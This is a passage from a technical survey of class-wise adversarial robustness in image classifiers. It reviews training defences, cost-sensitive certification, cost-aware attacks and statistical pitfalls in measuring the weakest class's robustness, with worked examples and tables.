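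Lee and colleagues think the difference arises because TRADES trains directly on clean pictures, while Mądry's method trains only on altered ones. When the altered pictures lie far from the originals, the network can assign the region around an original to a third class. This can't happen in a network with only two classes, and there the larger budget did help the class that received it, even with Mądry's method. As a further check, they trained on points drawn at random between each clean picture and its altered version. Larger budgets for weak classes then raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 2 points.

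This partly settles the disagreement with Wei and colleagues, whose evidence against large budgets for weak classes came from networks trained by Mądry's method.

### BAT

Balance adversarial training (BAT) tries to even out how hard images of each class are to attack, measured by the number of PGD steps needed to cause an error, and how often each class is wrongly predicted. Sun and colleagues found that the classes that take fewer steps to attack are less robust and also tend to be wrongly predicted more often.

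To balance the source classes, BAT stops the attack on each training picture as soon as it succeeds. It keeps the last version that the network still classified correctly, x_last, and the first version that it got wrong, x_first. An easily attacked cat therefore receives a smaller change than a sturdy truck. The training loss on these pictures is

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\text{last}}), y) + \beta\,\mathcal{K}\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x_{\text{first}})\right)$$

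To balance the target classes, BAT adds a penalty, weighted by α, whenever the predicted probabilities for x_last or x_first differ from the uniform distribution U, which gives every class the same probability:

$$\alpha\left[\mathcal{K}\left(U, f_\theta(x_{\text{last}})\right) + \mathcal{K}\left(U, f_\theta(x_{\text{first}})\right)\right]$$

Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, BAT had an average robust accuracy of 55.5% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 29.7%, compared with 52.6% and 26.2% for TRADES at β = 6. Under Adaptive AutoAttack, however, Lee and colleagues measured 45.9% and 17.8% for BAT, both several points below TRADES.

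The penalty on uneven probabilities is a plausible cause. If α were 1, the two terms that act on x_last would be lowest when the network gave 55% to the true class and 5% to each of the other nine. Ordinary PGD works poorly on networks that spread their probabilities evenly, as the HE defence showed. The figures for BAT's separate parts fit this explanation. With only the source classes balanced, worst-class robust accuracy under PGD was 26.1%, almost the same as with TRADES, and it improved only when Sun and colleagues added the uniform penalty. Running PGD on BAT with rescaled logits would be a simple test.

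BAT looks better beside a version of TRADES with similar clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues' measurements allow that comparison:

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 87.8% | 74.7% | 43.7% | 16.0% ± 1.2 |
| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% ± 1.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% ± 1.2 |

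BAT behaves much like TRADES with a low β, as one would expect from training on weaker attacks. Its average robustness is 2.2 points higher, but its 1.8-point gain on the weakest class is not much larger than the variation between networks.

Anti-bias soft label distillation also controls how evenly a network spreads its probabilities, but it does so separately for each class. It trains a small network using the predicted probabilities of a robust teacher as labels, and makes these labels sharper for hard classes and smoother for easy ones. If smoother labels make PGD less effective, PGD should overstate the robustness of the easy classes more than that of the weakest classes.

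### Penalising the confusion matrix

A more basic problem with BAT's second aim is that spreading errors evenly over the wrong classes doesn't make the errors rarer. It would hinder an attacker who needs cats classified as "dog", but not one who accepts any wrong answer.

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) has a version of the same problem, although it starts from a theorem about the weakest class. The theorem uses PAC-Bayesian analysis, which bounds a network's error on new data by a measure of its error on the training data plus a term that depends on the network and the data. In this theorem, the training measure is the spectral norm of the confusion matrix on attacked training pictures, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The paper proposes reducing this norm during training.

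The connection with the weakest class takes two steps. Let C be the confusion matrix, written as shares of each true class, with the correct answers on the diagonal set to zero. Each row then adds up to the robust error of its class, and the largest row sum is the worst-class robust error. A row with K − 1 non-zero entries adds up to at most √(K − 1) times its length as a vector, and no row is longer than the spectral norm. Therefore

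$$\text{worst-class robust error} \;\le\; \sqrt{K-1}\;\|C\|_2$$

A small enough norm would guarantee protection for every class, but in practice the guarantee is weak. In Tian and colleagues' TRADES test, the row for cats has a length of 0.33. With ten classes, the bound on error is at least three times that, or 99%, while the network's actual error on cats was 73.8%.

The norm can also fall without any gain for the weakest class. If the network scattered the same 738 errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, the length of the row would drop from 0.33 to 0.25, but an attacker who picks cats would succeed as often as before. The penalty also rewards fewer errors, so a network trained with it may still become more robust on cats. A lower norm isn't enough to show this, so the test results have to include the robust error of each class.

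### Targeted attacks in training

The defences so far all train against untargeted attacks. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, use targeted ones. During training, they monitor the class false positive score described earlier, which shows how often the network wrongly predicts each class. They then draw the target class for each attack at random, choosing classes with high scores more often. (Their printed formula for the attack adds the gradient of the loss on the target class, which would push the picture away from the target. A targeted attack has to subtract it.)

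If the network often mistakes other animals for cats, FAIR-TAT will push many pictures of dogs, deer and birds towards "cat" and train the network to keep their true labels. This makes the network less likely to predict "cat". Lowering β for dogs had the opposite effect, which helped the cats. FAIR-TAT thus most directly protects other classes from being mistaken for the frequent wrong answer. Pictures of cats may be no harder to attack, or even easier.

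Medi and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy on hard classes, both on clean pictures and under attack. This could still fit the argument above. Dogs, deer and birds are weak classes too, so protecting them can make robustness more equal even if cats gain little. Targeted attacks are also weaker than untargeted ones, and training on weaker attacks usually reduces clean accuracy less.

TRIX, the 2025 method from the same group, deliberately trains weak classes against stronger, untargeted attacks and strong classes against weaker attacks targeted at a random wrong class. Medi and colleagues argue that the network learns to ignore non-robust features for strong classes early in training, so those classes don't need strong attacks. In a TRADES network, they found that robust accuracy fell much faster on cats, birds and deer than on automobiles and trucks as the attack budget grew.

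By DAFA's reasoning, using weaker training attacks on strong classes should help cats only when those classes are close to cats. Weakening them for horses and frogs could therefore help cats, but weakening them for automobiles would mostly help trucks, which are already robust.

Medi and colleagues report that TRIX improves worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, including under AutoAttack. TRIX also adopts class-wise loss weights and budgets from earlier work, so a gain over plain TRADES doesn't by itself show that mixing the two types of attack helps. DAFA is a better baseline than TRADES because its loss weights alone gained 6.8 points on the weakest CIFAR-10 class. Medi and colleagues say that methods such as DAFA often lower clean accuracy or make it less equal across classes. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results hardly support this, since DAFA lowered average clean accuracy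 by 0.4 points and raised that of the weakest class by 2.2.

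## Can a defender protect only the classes that matter most?

A defender can do this if they know which errors are most serious and accept weaker protection elsewhere. In a 2025 test on CIFAR-10, training that favoured cats raised the share of cat pictures with a guarantee against small changes from 27% to 55%, without lowering overall accuracy. But the same training made the network misclassify more than half of all dog pictures, even with no attacker.

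Class weights, DAFA and similar defences are meant to make all classes equally robust, which makes sense if errors on every class do similar harm. If one class matters far more than the others, a defender may prefer to concentrate on protecting it and leave some of the others weak.

### The cost matrix

A cost matrix C has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Its entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker pushes a picture of class j into class k, and correct answers cost nothing. It refines the earlier harm formula, which had a single price per class. A made-up matrix for three traffic signs might look like this:

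| True sign | Read as "stop" | Read as "30" | Read as "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| **30** | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| **80** | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose that targeted attacks succeed this often:

| True sign | Read as "stop" | Read as "30" | Read as "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | – | 10% | 4% |
| **30** | 5% | – | 60% |
| **80** | 10% | 70% | – |

The 80 sign is the weakest class, so a defender who wants equal robustness would start there. The most harmful errors are on stop signs. But an attacker who chooses both the true class and the target class in advance does the most expected harm by turning a 30 sign into an 80 sign. This attack succeeds 60% of the time and each success has a harm of 20, so its expected harm is 12, compared with 5 for the best attack on a stop sign and 3.5 for the best attack on an 80 sign. If the defender reduces the attack's success rate to 25%,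 its expected harm falls to 5. To lower the maximum expected harm further, the defender has to protect stop signs too.

Many cost matrices would have a block structure, with low values for errors within a group of similar classes and high values for errors between groups. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Avery Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021; not the Ma of the study on larger training budgets) treats only errors between groups as serious. On CIFAR-10 the groups are animals and vehicles, and about 76% of the errors that PGD caused in an adversarially trained network were within a group. Such a matrix would therefore give low values to most of the errors in a standard robustness test.

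Errors between groups of classes are also harder to cause deliberately. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) ran targeted PGD on every pair of CIFAR-10 classes and found that attacks across groups succeeded less often than attacks within them, especially on a robust network. The more serious errors may therefore be easier for a defender to prevent.

### A fixed weight on one class

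Besides the adaptive weights described earlier, Benz and colleagues tried multiplying the loss on cats by a fixed number throughout training. The last row of the table follows from the other two:

| Weight on cats | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cats | 83.7% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 60.9% |
| Average of the other nine classes | 93.9% | 91.5% | 89.6% | 78.8% | 56.9% |

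These are clean accuracies of an ordinarily trained network, so they are not direct evidence about attacks, but they show how much a crude weight on one class can reduce accuracy on the others. At a weight of 100, accuracy on cats rises by 13.3 points, while accuracy on the other nine classes falls by an average of 37 points each. If all classes are equally common, this trade is worthwhile only when misclassifying a cat is more than 25 times as harmful as misclassifying anything else. A network can always do well on cats by predicting "cat" more often, and a large weight on the cat loss rewards that.

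Cost-weighted training also has a mixed record in settings without an attacker. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) assigned each image its own error cost and compared several cost-aware training methods. None consistently reduced the cost of errors on real datasets, and the effects rarely exceeded 0.7 percentage points.

### Certifying against costly errors

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) builds the cost matrix into a defence with a proven guarantee. A certificate shows that no change within the budget can cause a given error, whereas PGD can only show that an attack failed.

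For a picture x of class j and a wrong class k, the certificate depends on the smallest lead that the score for j can have over the score for k anywhere within the budget. Computing this exactly is too slow. Zhang and Evans use an earlier method that replaces each of the network's activation functions with a set of linear inequalities. The inequalities allow every output the real network could produce, plus some it couldn't, so the result J_jk(x) is a lower bound on the smallest lead. If J_jk(x) is positive, no change within the budget can make the network classify the picture as k.

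Ordinary certified training wants J_jk(x) to be positive for all nine wrong classes. Zhang and Evans need it only for the set Ω_j of wrong classes that have a cost. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \alpha \sum_{j} \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\,y_i=j} \log\left(1 + \sum_{k \in \Omega_j} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_{jk}(x_i)}\right)$$

where N_j is the number of pictures in class j. The first term is the usual loss on clean pictures of every class. The second penalises missing or narrow guarantees, but only against costly errors, and α sets its weight.

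C_jk has less influence than one might expect. For a class with only one penalized error, when J is far below zero, the penalty falls at nearly the same rate as J improves, whether C_jk is 1 or 10. Raising C_jk from 1 to 10 mainly makes training continue until the lead is about 2.3 (ln 10) larger. This widens the safety margin but adds little training effort on pictures that are far from certifiable.

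The table compares this method with the same kind of certified training when every error counts equally. The budget is 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the usual one. The last column gives the share of pictures without a certificate, which is the most that any attack within the budget could achieve:

| Dataset | Errors to prevent | Clean error, all classes | Pictures without a certificate |
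|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 read as 9 | 3.4% to 3.0% | 10.1% to 1.0% |
| MNIST | 8 read as anything else | 3.4% to 3.4% | 22.3% to 5.8% |
| MNIST | Odd digits read as anything else | 3.4% to 3.3% | 14.5% to 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog read as bird | 31.8% to 27.9% | 19.9% to 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat read as airplane | 31.8% to 28.6% | 9.3% to 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog read as anything else | 31.8% to 30.7% | 57.2% to 28.9% |
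| CIFAR-10 | Truck read as anything else | 31.8% to 31.6% | 35.6% to 15.4% |

The gains shrink as the defender tries to prevent more kinds of error. Training against a single pair of classes reduced the number of uncertified pictures by 66–94%. The reduction was 49–75% for a single source class and about 30% for half of all digit errors.

Cost-sensitive training appears to preserve overall accuracy only because the baseline has already lost accuracy by being trained for robustness against all 90 possible errors. In a separate MNIST comparison, an ordinarily trained network had a clean error of 0.9%, while the cost-sensitive one had 3.4%. Zhang and Evans also chose α under a cap on clean error, and a larger α would have given more protection but lower accuracy. Cost-sensitive training also reduces robustness to the errors assigned zero cost, which their tables for these tasks don't report.

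They also tested cost-weighted training without the robust part. On MNIST, they set the cost of reading digit j as a larger digit k at (k − j)², with a small cost for errors in the other direction. Weighted training reduced the cost of clean errors from 0.054 to 0.016, but the certified cost under attack stayed at 85.197, the maximum possible on the MNIST test set. Because the certification method guaranteed no robustness for either network, the comparison can't show which network would do better against a real attack.

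This cost measure also exaggerates the harm. It adds up the costs of all the errors that the certificate fails to rule out, which can total 285 for an image of a zero. But an attacker can cause only one error per image, and the largest cost is 81, for reading 0 as 9.

### Certificates from random noise

The convex method works only for small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted a method that also works for large ones. Randomised smoothing adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the picture can shift these frequencies only by a limited amount. If the correct class has frequency p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

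$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This r is the certified radius.

Xin and colleagues compute the radius using the most frequent class that would be a harmful mistake, instead of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a 30 sign are classified as "30" 60% of the time, "stop" 36% and "80" 4%. The ordinary radius, which uses the runner-up "stop", is 0.15. If only "80" is harmful, the radius is 0.50. A change of length 0.4 might still turn the answer into "stop", but it can't turn it into "80". The radius against harmful classes is never smaller than the ordinary one, and it is larger whenever the runner-up is harmless.

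The exact frequencies are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples. The standard procedure assumes that every answer other than the top one went to a single rival class. Xin and colleagues also estimate the frequency of each costly class separately, then use whichever of the two procedures gives the larger radius. For cat images with one costly class, the separate estimates gave the larger radius at least 98% of the time.

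The new radius works with any network, but they also train for it. Their method, Margin-CS, minimises the usual loss on noisy pictures plus a penalty on small radii:

$$L_{\text{noisy}} + \lambda_1\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[M(r;\gamma_1)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{costly}}\left[\sum_{k \in \Omega_y} C_{yk}\,M(r_k;\gamma_2)\right]\right)$$

Here r_k is the radius against class k alone, and M(r; γ) equals γ − r when r lies between 0 and γ, and zero otherwise. A picture is "costly" if its class has at least one costly error. Xin and colleagues set γ₁ to 4 and γ₂ to 16, so training keeps enlarging a costly picture's radius well past the point where it would stop for other pictures.

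The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a certified radius above 0.5. The first column of figures takes the best of four smoothing methods that ignore costs. SmoothAdv-CS is one of those four with a higher weight on the costly classes:

| Errors to prevent | Best general method | SmoothAdv-CS | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat read as anything else | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Cat read as bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
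| Cat read as dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Bird or deer read as anything else | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |

Overall clean accuracy was between 65% and 68% for every method in the table. (The paper also reports a certified cost. For a single pair with a price of 1, this should equal the share of uncertified pictures, but the published figures don't match.)

Plain weighting protects a whole class almost as well as Margin-CS, which helps more when the defender wants to prevent one particular error. The best weight was nearly always 1.1, which was enough to double the protection of cats. As published, the formula averages the loss separately over cats and over all other pictures, so a weight of 1.1 would make each cat count about ten times as much as any other picture.

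Compared with Zhang and Evans's method at a radius of 0.25, Margin-CS certified about the same share of cats against being misclassified as dogs (93.5% and 92.4%), but its overall accuracy was higher, at 80.9% instead of 61.2%. It also runs on the full ImageNet dataset, where it raised the certified share of street signs from 58% with basic smoothing to 84%, while overall accuracy fell from 58.4% to 53.4%.

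### Which classes pay

A stable average can hide a large transfer between classes. Xin and colleagues compared the clean errors of Margin-CS, trained to protect cats, with those of MACER, a general smoothing method:

| | MACER | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Cats misclassified | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Dogs read as cats | 13.6% | 44.3% |
| Dogs read as something else | 17.4% | 9.2% |

The share of dogs misclassified rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. Xin and colleagues call this acceptable because the test assigns no penalty to errors on dogs. But dogs are now an easy target for an attacker who would settle for any error.

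A defender who wants still more protection eventually loses overall accuracy as well. When Xin and colleagues raised λ₁ and λ₂ together from 1 to 6, the certified share of the costly class rose from 22% to 81%, and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

The most realistic test of Margin-CS used photographs of skin lesions and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Margin-CS recognised 41.3% of malignant lesions and certified 34.4%, compared with 15.0% and 11.8% for basic smoothing. That is a clear improvement, but the network still misses 59% of malignant lesions even without an attack.

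### An attacker who knows the costs

A defender can also take costs into account after training, by changing how the network's probabilities become an answer. The minimum-cost rule picks the class k with the lowest expected cost, Σ_j C_jk p(j|x), rather than the most likely class. In the traffic-sign example, suppose the network gives a sign a 20% chance of being "stop" and an 80% chance of being "30". The expected cost is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for answering "30" and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for answering "stop", so the rule answers "stop". For the skin lesions, setting the cost of a missed malignancy at ten times that of a false alarm would justify a warning whenever the chance of malignancy exceeds 9%.

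Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, designed an attack on this rule for an attacker who knows the cost matrix. It changes the picture to make even the cheapest answer look as expensive as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \min_k \sum_j C_{jk}\, p(j \mid x+\delta)$$

This "maxi-min" attack doesn't need the true class. It pushes the picture towards a point where every answer seems risky, instead of towards one chosen wrong answer.

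They tested it on an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a budget of 16 levels and ten attack steps. They picked 100 of the 1,000 classes at random as "sensitive". Reading a sensitive class as an insensitive one cost 200, the reverse cost 5, and errors within each group cost 1 or 2. The results were:

| Attack | Accuracy, most likely class | Cost, most likely class | Accuracy, minimum-cost rule | Cost, minimum-cost rule |
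|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Targeted at a random class | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Targeted at a costly class | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Knowing the costs helps the attacker considerably against a network that doesn't account for them, since the maxi-min attack more than doubles the average cost. Against the minimum-cost rule, the attack adds only about 1.1 to the average cost. Even under attack, the average cost is lower with that rule than with the usual rule and no attacker.

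The high penalty on one kind of error explains much of this, because it means that caution alone can greatly lower the average penalty. A classifier that ignored the image and always predicted the same sensitive class would have an average penalty of 4.7, lower than the usual rule's 6.47 on clean images.

Targeted attacks lowered accuracy by about 20 points under the cautious minimum-cost rule, compared with 11 under the usual rule. An attacker who only wants to cause false alarms, such as making cars brake for stop signs that aren't there, may therefore find the cautious system easier to exploit.

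When the attacker adjusted the network's probabilities to match its real accuracy, the cost under the minimum-cost rule rose from 3.50 to 4.16. When the defender made the same adjustment, the cost fell back to 3.39. Hartnett and colleagues treat the choices as a game and conclude that both sides should adjust. These results come from ten-step attacks, which are weak. With 100 or 200 steps, the attacks did significantly better, and the maxi-min attack lost some of its lead over targeted attacks against the minimum-cost rule.

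A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows. If a picture has a certified radius of 0.5 against "80", no change smaller than 0.5 can make the classifier label it "80". An attacker who sees the cost matrix learns only which errors the defender did not protect against.

### When equal protection is safer

All of these defences need someone to decide how bad each kind of error is. Hartnett and colleagues asked whether missing a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and chose most of their own weights arbitrarily. The attacker's preferences are also unknown and may differ from the operator's.

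Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, propose a method for defenders with partial knowledge of the attacker's goal. The defender lists the attacker's plausible goals and trains against the worst of them. A short list allows higher clean accuracy but may leave out the real goal. If the list includes every possible goal, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

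A defender can gain a lot by narrowing the list of errors that matter. Ehrenberg and colleagues measured an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 45.5% accuracy against an attacker who accepts any error. If only three wrong answers per class were useful to the attacker, accuracy averaged 58.5%, and with only one it averaged 69.9%. Adversarial training had also lowered the network's clean accuracy by 13 points, partly in exchange for resistance to errors that such an attacker doesn't want.

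The same reasoning applies to source classes. Suppose the defender knows only that no error does more than some amount of harm h, and that errors on any class might do that much. In the worst case, the most harmful errors are on the weakest class, so the best defence is to make that class more robust. A defender who can't rank the classes by how harmful their errors are should therefore aim to protect them equally.

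Equal protection is also safer when the class most like the protected one matters too. Protecting cats while leaving dogs more vulnerable is harmless in a benchmark, but in a driving system the class most easily confused with "pedestrian" might be "cyclist", and training that ignores errors on cyclists could make them the easier target. The defender would have to penalize errors on both classes heavily, but in Xin and colleagues' tests, protecting two similar classes (birds and deer) raised the certified share by 17 points, compared with 28 for cats alone.

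## How should a model be tested against an attacker who picks the class?

A tester should run a strong attack on every class, use some of the images to find the weakest class, and use the rest to measure how often the attack succeeds on that class. The tester has to repeat the whole process for every new network, because training can change which class is weakest. GF-Score, a 2026 method that scores classes without attacking them, is much faster, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

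### What an average leaves open

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up the public leaderboard of that name, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack over all classes together. For K classes of equal size and an average robust accuracy A, the worst-class robust accuracy W can be anything in the range

$$\max\left(0,\; KA - (K-1)\right) \;\le\; W \;\le\; A$$

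With ten classes and an average accuracy of 50%, the weakest class could have any accuracy from 0% to 50%. Even with an average of 95%, one class could be at 50%.

Testers can measure each class without running more attacks, because AutoAttack already records whether it succeeded on each picture. They only have to sort the results by true class. A full run can be slow (11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a WideResNet-28-10), but a lighter attack may be enough for a first look. Croce and colleagues compared classes across their collection of models using one of AutoAttack's attacks, with three target classes and 20 steps for each. The results differed from the full evaluation's by less than half a point on average.

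Even when the average difference is small, the difference in the weak classes can be larger, and using Temperature-PGD changed which class ranked second-weakest. AutoAttack's own warning can also miss a drop in a weak class, because it appears only when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers overall accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. On CIFAR-10, 0.2 points is 20 pictures. If all 20 were cats, robust accuracy on cats would fall by 2 points without triggering the warning.

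### Why the weakest class looks weaker than it is

Suppose that every class has a true robust accuracy of exactly 50%. The measured values will still differ by chance, and the lowest of them will be below 50%. The standard error for one class with n pictures is √(0.25/n), and the lowest value falls further as the number of classes grows:

| Test set | Standard error per class | Lowest measured value, on average |
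|---|---|---|
| 10 classes of 1,000 pictures (CIFAR-10) | 1.6 points | 48% |
| 100 classes of 100 pictures (CIFAR-100) | 5.0 points | 38% |
| 1,000 classes of 50 pictures (ImageNet) | 7.1 points | 27% |

In the last row, a tester would report a worst-class robust accuracy of 27% for a model with no weak class. The strongest class's accuracy would be overestimated by the same amount, so the gap between best and worst would appear to be about 45 points.

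RobustBench's ImageNet test is far too small for this purpose. To save time, it uses 5,000 randomly chosen pictures, about five per class. If every class had exactly five pictures and a true robust accuracy of 50%, about 31 of the 1,000 classes would score 0% by chance. With random selection, about five classes would have no pictures.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that sampling noise also inflates several common measures of inequality between groups, including the largest difference and the variance. It warns that developers may then give up more accuracy than necessary to close gaps that are partly noise. For the variance of robust accuracy across classes, the inflation is roughly the average of A_c(1 − A_c)/n, which a tester can subtract. At 50% accuracy, it is 0.00025 on CIFAR-10, negligible compared with the variances of 0.012 to 0.039 that Ma and colleagues reported,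 but it rises to 0.005 with 50 pictures per class.

On CIFAR-10, the bias hardly matters when one class is clearly the weakest. It matters more after a successful defence, because the weakest classes are then nearly tied. If four classes each have a true robust accuracy of 30%, the lowest of their measured accuracies will be about 1.5 points too low on average. Comparing models by their lowest class accuracy therefore slightly understates the benefit of defences that make class accuracies more equal.

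### Choosing on one half and measuring on the other

The lowest measured class accuracy is too low because the same pictures are used both to select the class and to measure it. A class that happened to get hard pictures is more likely to be selected, and those pictures then lower its measured accuracy. The remedy is to split each class's pictures in half, pick the weakest class on one half, and measure only that class on the other.

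In the ImageNet example, each half has 25 pictures per class. The lowest class accuracy in the first half would average about 19%. In the second half, that same class would average 50%, which is its true accuracy.

The split test can err in the other direction, because the first half may pick the wrong class, and any other class is at least as robust as the weakest. On average, the true worst-class robust accuracy therefore lies between the two results:

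$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{lowest measured value}\right] \;\le\; \min_c A_c \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{chosen class on the other half}\right]$$

The right-hand side is also the model's accuracy against an attacker who first tests it on as many pictures per class as the first half contains, then attacks new pictures from the class that looked weakest.

Halving the data makes the measurement noisier. For a class with 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.9 points. The tester can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the test and averaging the two results. If both halves give the same class, the average is that class's accuracy on all its pictures, so no precision is lost.

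With 25 pictures per class in each half, an ImageNet test is still too noisy to measure the robustness of a single class, since the standard error can reach 10 points. Such a small sample is better suited to measuring the weakest classes as a group. For example, the tester could pick the 20 weakest classes on one half and pool their 500 pictures in the other, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. An attacker who can choose inputs freely loses little by using 20 weak classes instead of one.

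### Why every network needs its own test

If a defence protects the weakest class, such as cats, a tester who keeps measuring only that class will overestimate the defence. Li and Liu varied the weight that TRADES gave to the class that was weakest at the start. When they raised the weight from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class robust accuracy rose by 23% of its starting value and the average hardly changed. Part of that gain came from correcting a low starting weight, since an equal share among ten classes is 0.10. When they raised the weight further, from 0.15 to 0.25, both figures fell, probably because another class had become the weakest. A test of the original class alone would have missed that change.

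A class that is weak under one perturbation norm may also not be weak under another. In Croce and colleagues' collection, the deer class lost an unusually large amount of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks.

Even two saved versions of the same network need separate tests. Wei and colleagues saw the weakest class's robustness change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs. With 1,000 pictures per class, sampling noise would explain a change of only about 2 points, so most of the change is real. A developer who saves the version with the highest worst-class figure should also measure it again on new pictures, because the highest of many noisy figures is usually too high.

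Repeating the attack adds little, because the results barely change between runs. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of average robust accuracy was at most 0.018 points. For their CIFAR-10 models it was at most 0.016, so even if all of that variation fell on one of the ten classes, that class's standard deviation would be only 0.16 points. It is much more important to repeat the training, since worst-class robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across Pethick and colleagues' three runs of CFOL. If two methods both vary that much and each is trained three times, the difference between their average results has a standard error of 4.2 points.

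Comparing training methods requires testing several runs of each, but someone about to deploy a network needs to test that particular network, because its robust accuracy on the weakest class may be well below the method's average for that measure.

### GF-Score

Shah and colleagues published GF-Score in April 2026 as a way to audit classes without any attack. It extends a method by Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, which needs only one ordinary pass through the network per picture and ran 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. An image generator supplies the pictures. If p_k is the network's output for class k, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then the score of a picture x with true class y is

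$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\max\left(p_y - \max_{k \neq y} p_k,\; 0\right)$$

A picture with an output of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.5 for the runner-up scores 1.25 × 0.3, or about 0.38. A misclassified picture scores zero. GREAT Score is the average over all pictures, and GF-Score takes the average for each class separately. Shah and colleagues then summarise the K class scores Ω_1, …, Ω_K, with mean Ω̄, in four measures:

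| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness disparity index | max Ω_k − min Ω_k | Gap between the best and worst class |
| Gini coefficient | Σ_i Σ_j \|Ω_i − Ω_j\| / (2K²Ω̄) | Inequality relative to the mean; 0 if all classes are equal |
| Worst-case class robustness | min Ω_k | Score of the weakest class |
| Fairness-penalised score | Ω̄ − 0.5 × (max Ω_k − min Ω_k) | Mean score with a deduction for the gap |

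They applied these measures to 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. Even in the four CIFAR-10 models where the weakest class was dog instead of cat, cat scored at most 0.015 higher than dog.

Two ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their weakest class. Since every misclassified picture scores zero, these models must misclassify nearly all pictures of that class even without an attacker. A table of each class's error rate on unattacked pictures would also have revealed this weakness.

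### Are more robust models less fair?

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to be less equal across classes. Their evidence is that the disparity index rises with the average score. But the index is an absolute gap, so it grows whenever all the scores grow in proportion. If a model's class scores range from 0.05 to 0.15 and training triples them all, the weakest class's score rises to 0.15 and the Gini coefficient stays the same, but the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.30.

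Their table of CIFAR-10 models gives the following rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order and −1 means the reverse order:

| | Gap between classes | Gini coefficient | Weakest class's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.90 | −0.81 | 0.93 |
| RobustBench accuracy | 0.60 | −0.67 | 0.74 |

As robustness increases, the absolute gap grows, but relative inequality falls and the weakest class's score rises. The same is true of the five ImageNet models, where the Gini coefficient falls steadily from 0.454 for the least robust model to 0.299 for the most robust.

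A model with a small gap can still score poorly on its weakest class. The model that Shah and colleagues call the fairest, from Wu and colleagues' 2020 paper on adversarial weight perturbation, has a gap of only 0.11, but its weakest class scores 0.047. The model with the highest weakest-class score has a gap of 0.32, and that class scores 0.335, about seven times as much. If the scores track robustness, an attacker who picks the class would do much better against the "fairest" model.

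In RobustBench's 2021 analysis, Croce and colleagues had already found the same pattern using attacks. Among both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes, divided by the average, generally fell as the average rose. One exception was MART, whose relative spread was noticeably higher than that of other methods with a similar average of around 57%.

These results are consistent with those of Benz and colleagues, whom Shah and colleagues cite in support, because Benz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, whereas GF-Score compares adversarially trained networks with one another. Adversarial training could widen the gaps between classes, and better versions of it could then narrow them.

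### What the score guarantees

Shah and colleagues describe their scores as certified. Each class score is an average over pictures, so it would not guarantee anything about a particular picture, even if the bound for every picture were valid. A class score of 0.3 could mean that half the pictures score 0.6 and the other half score zero.

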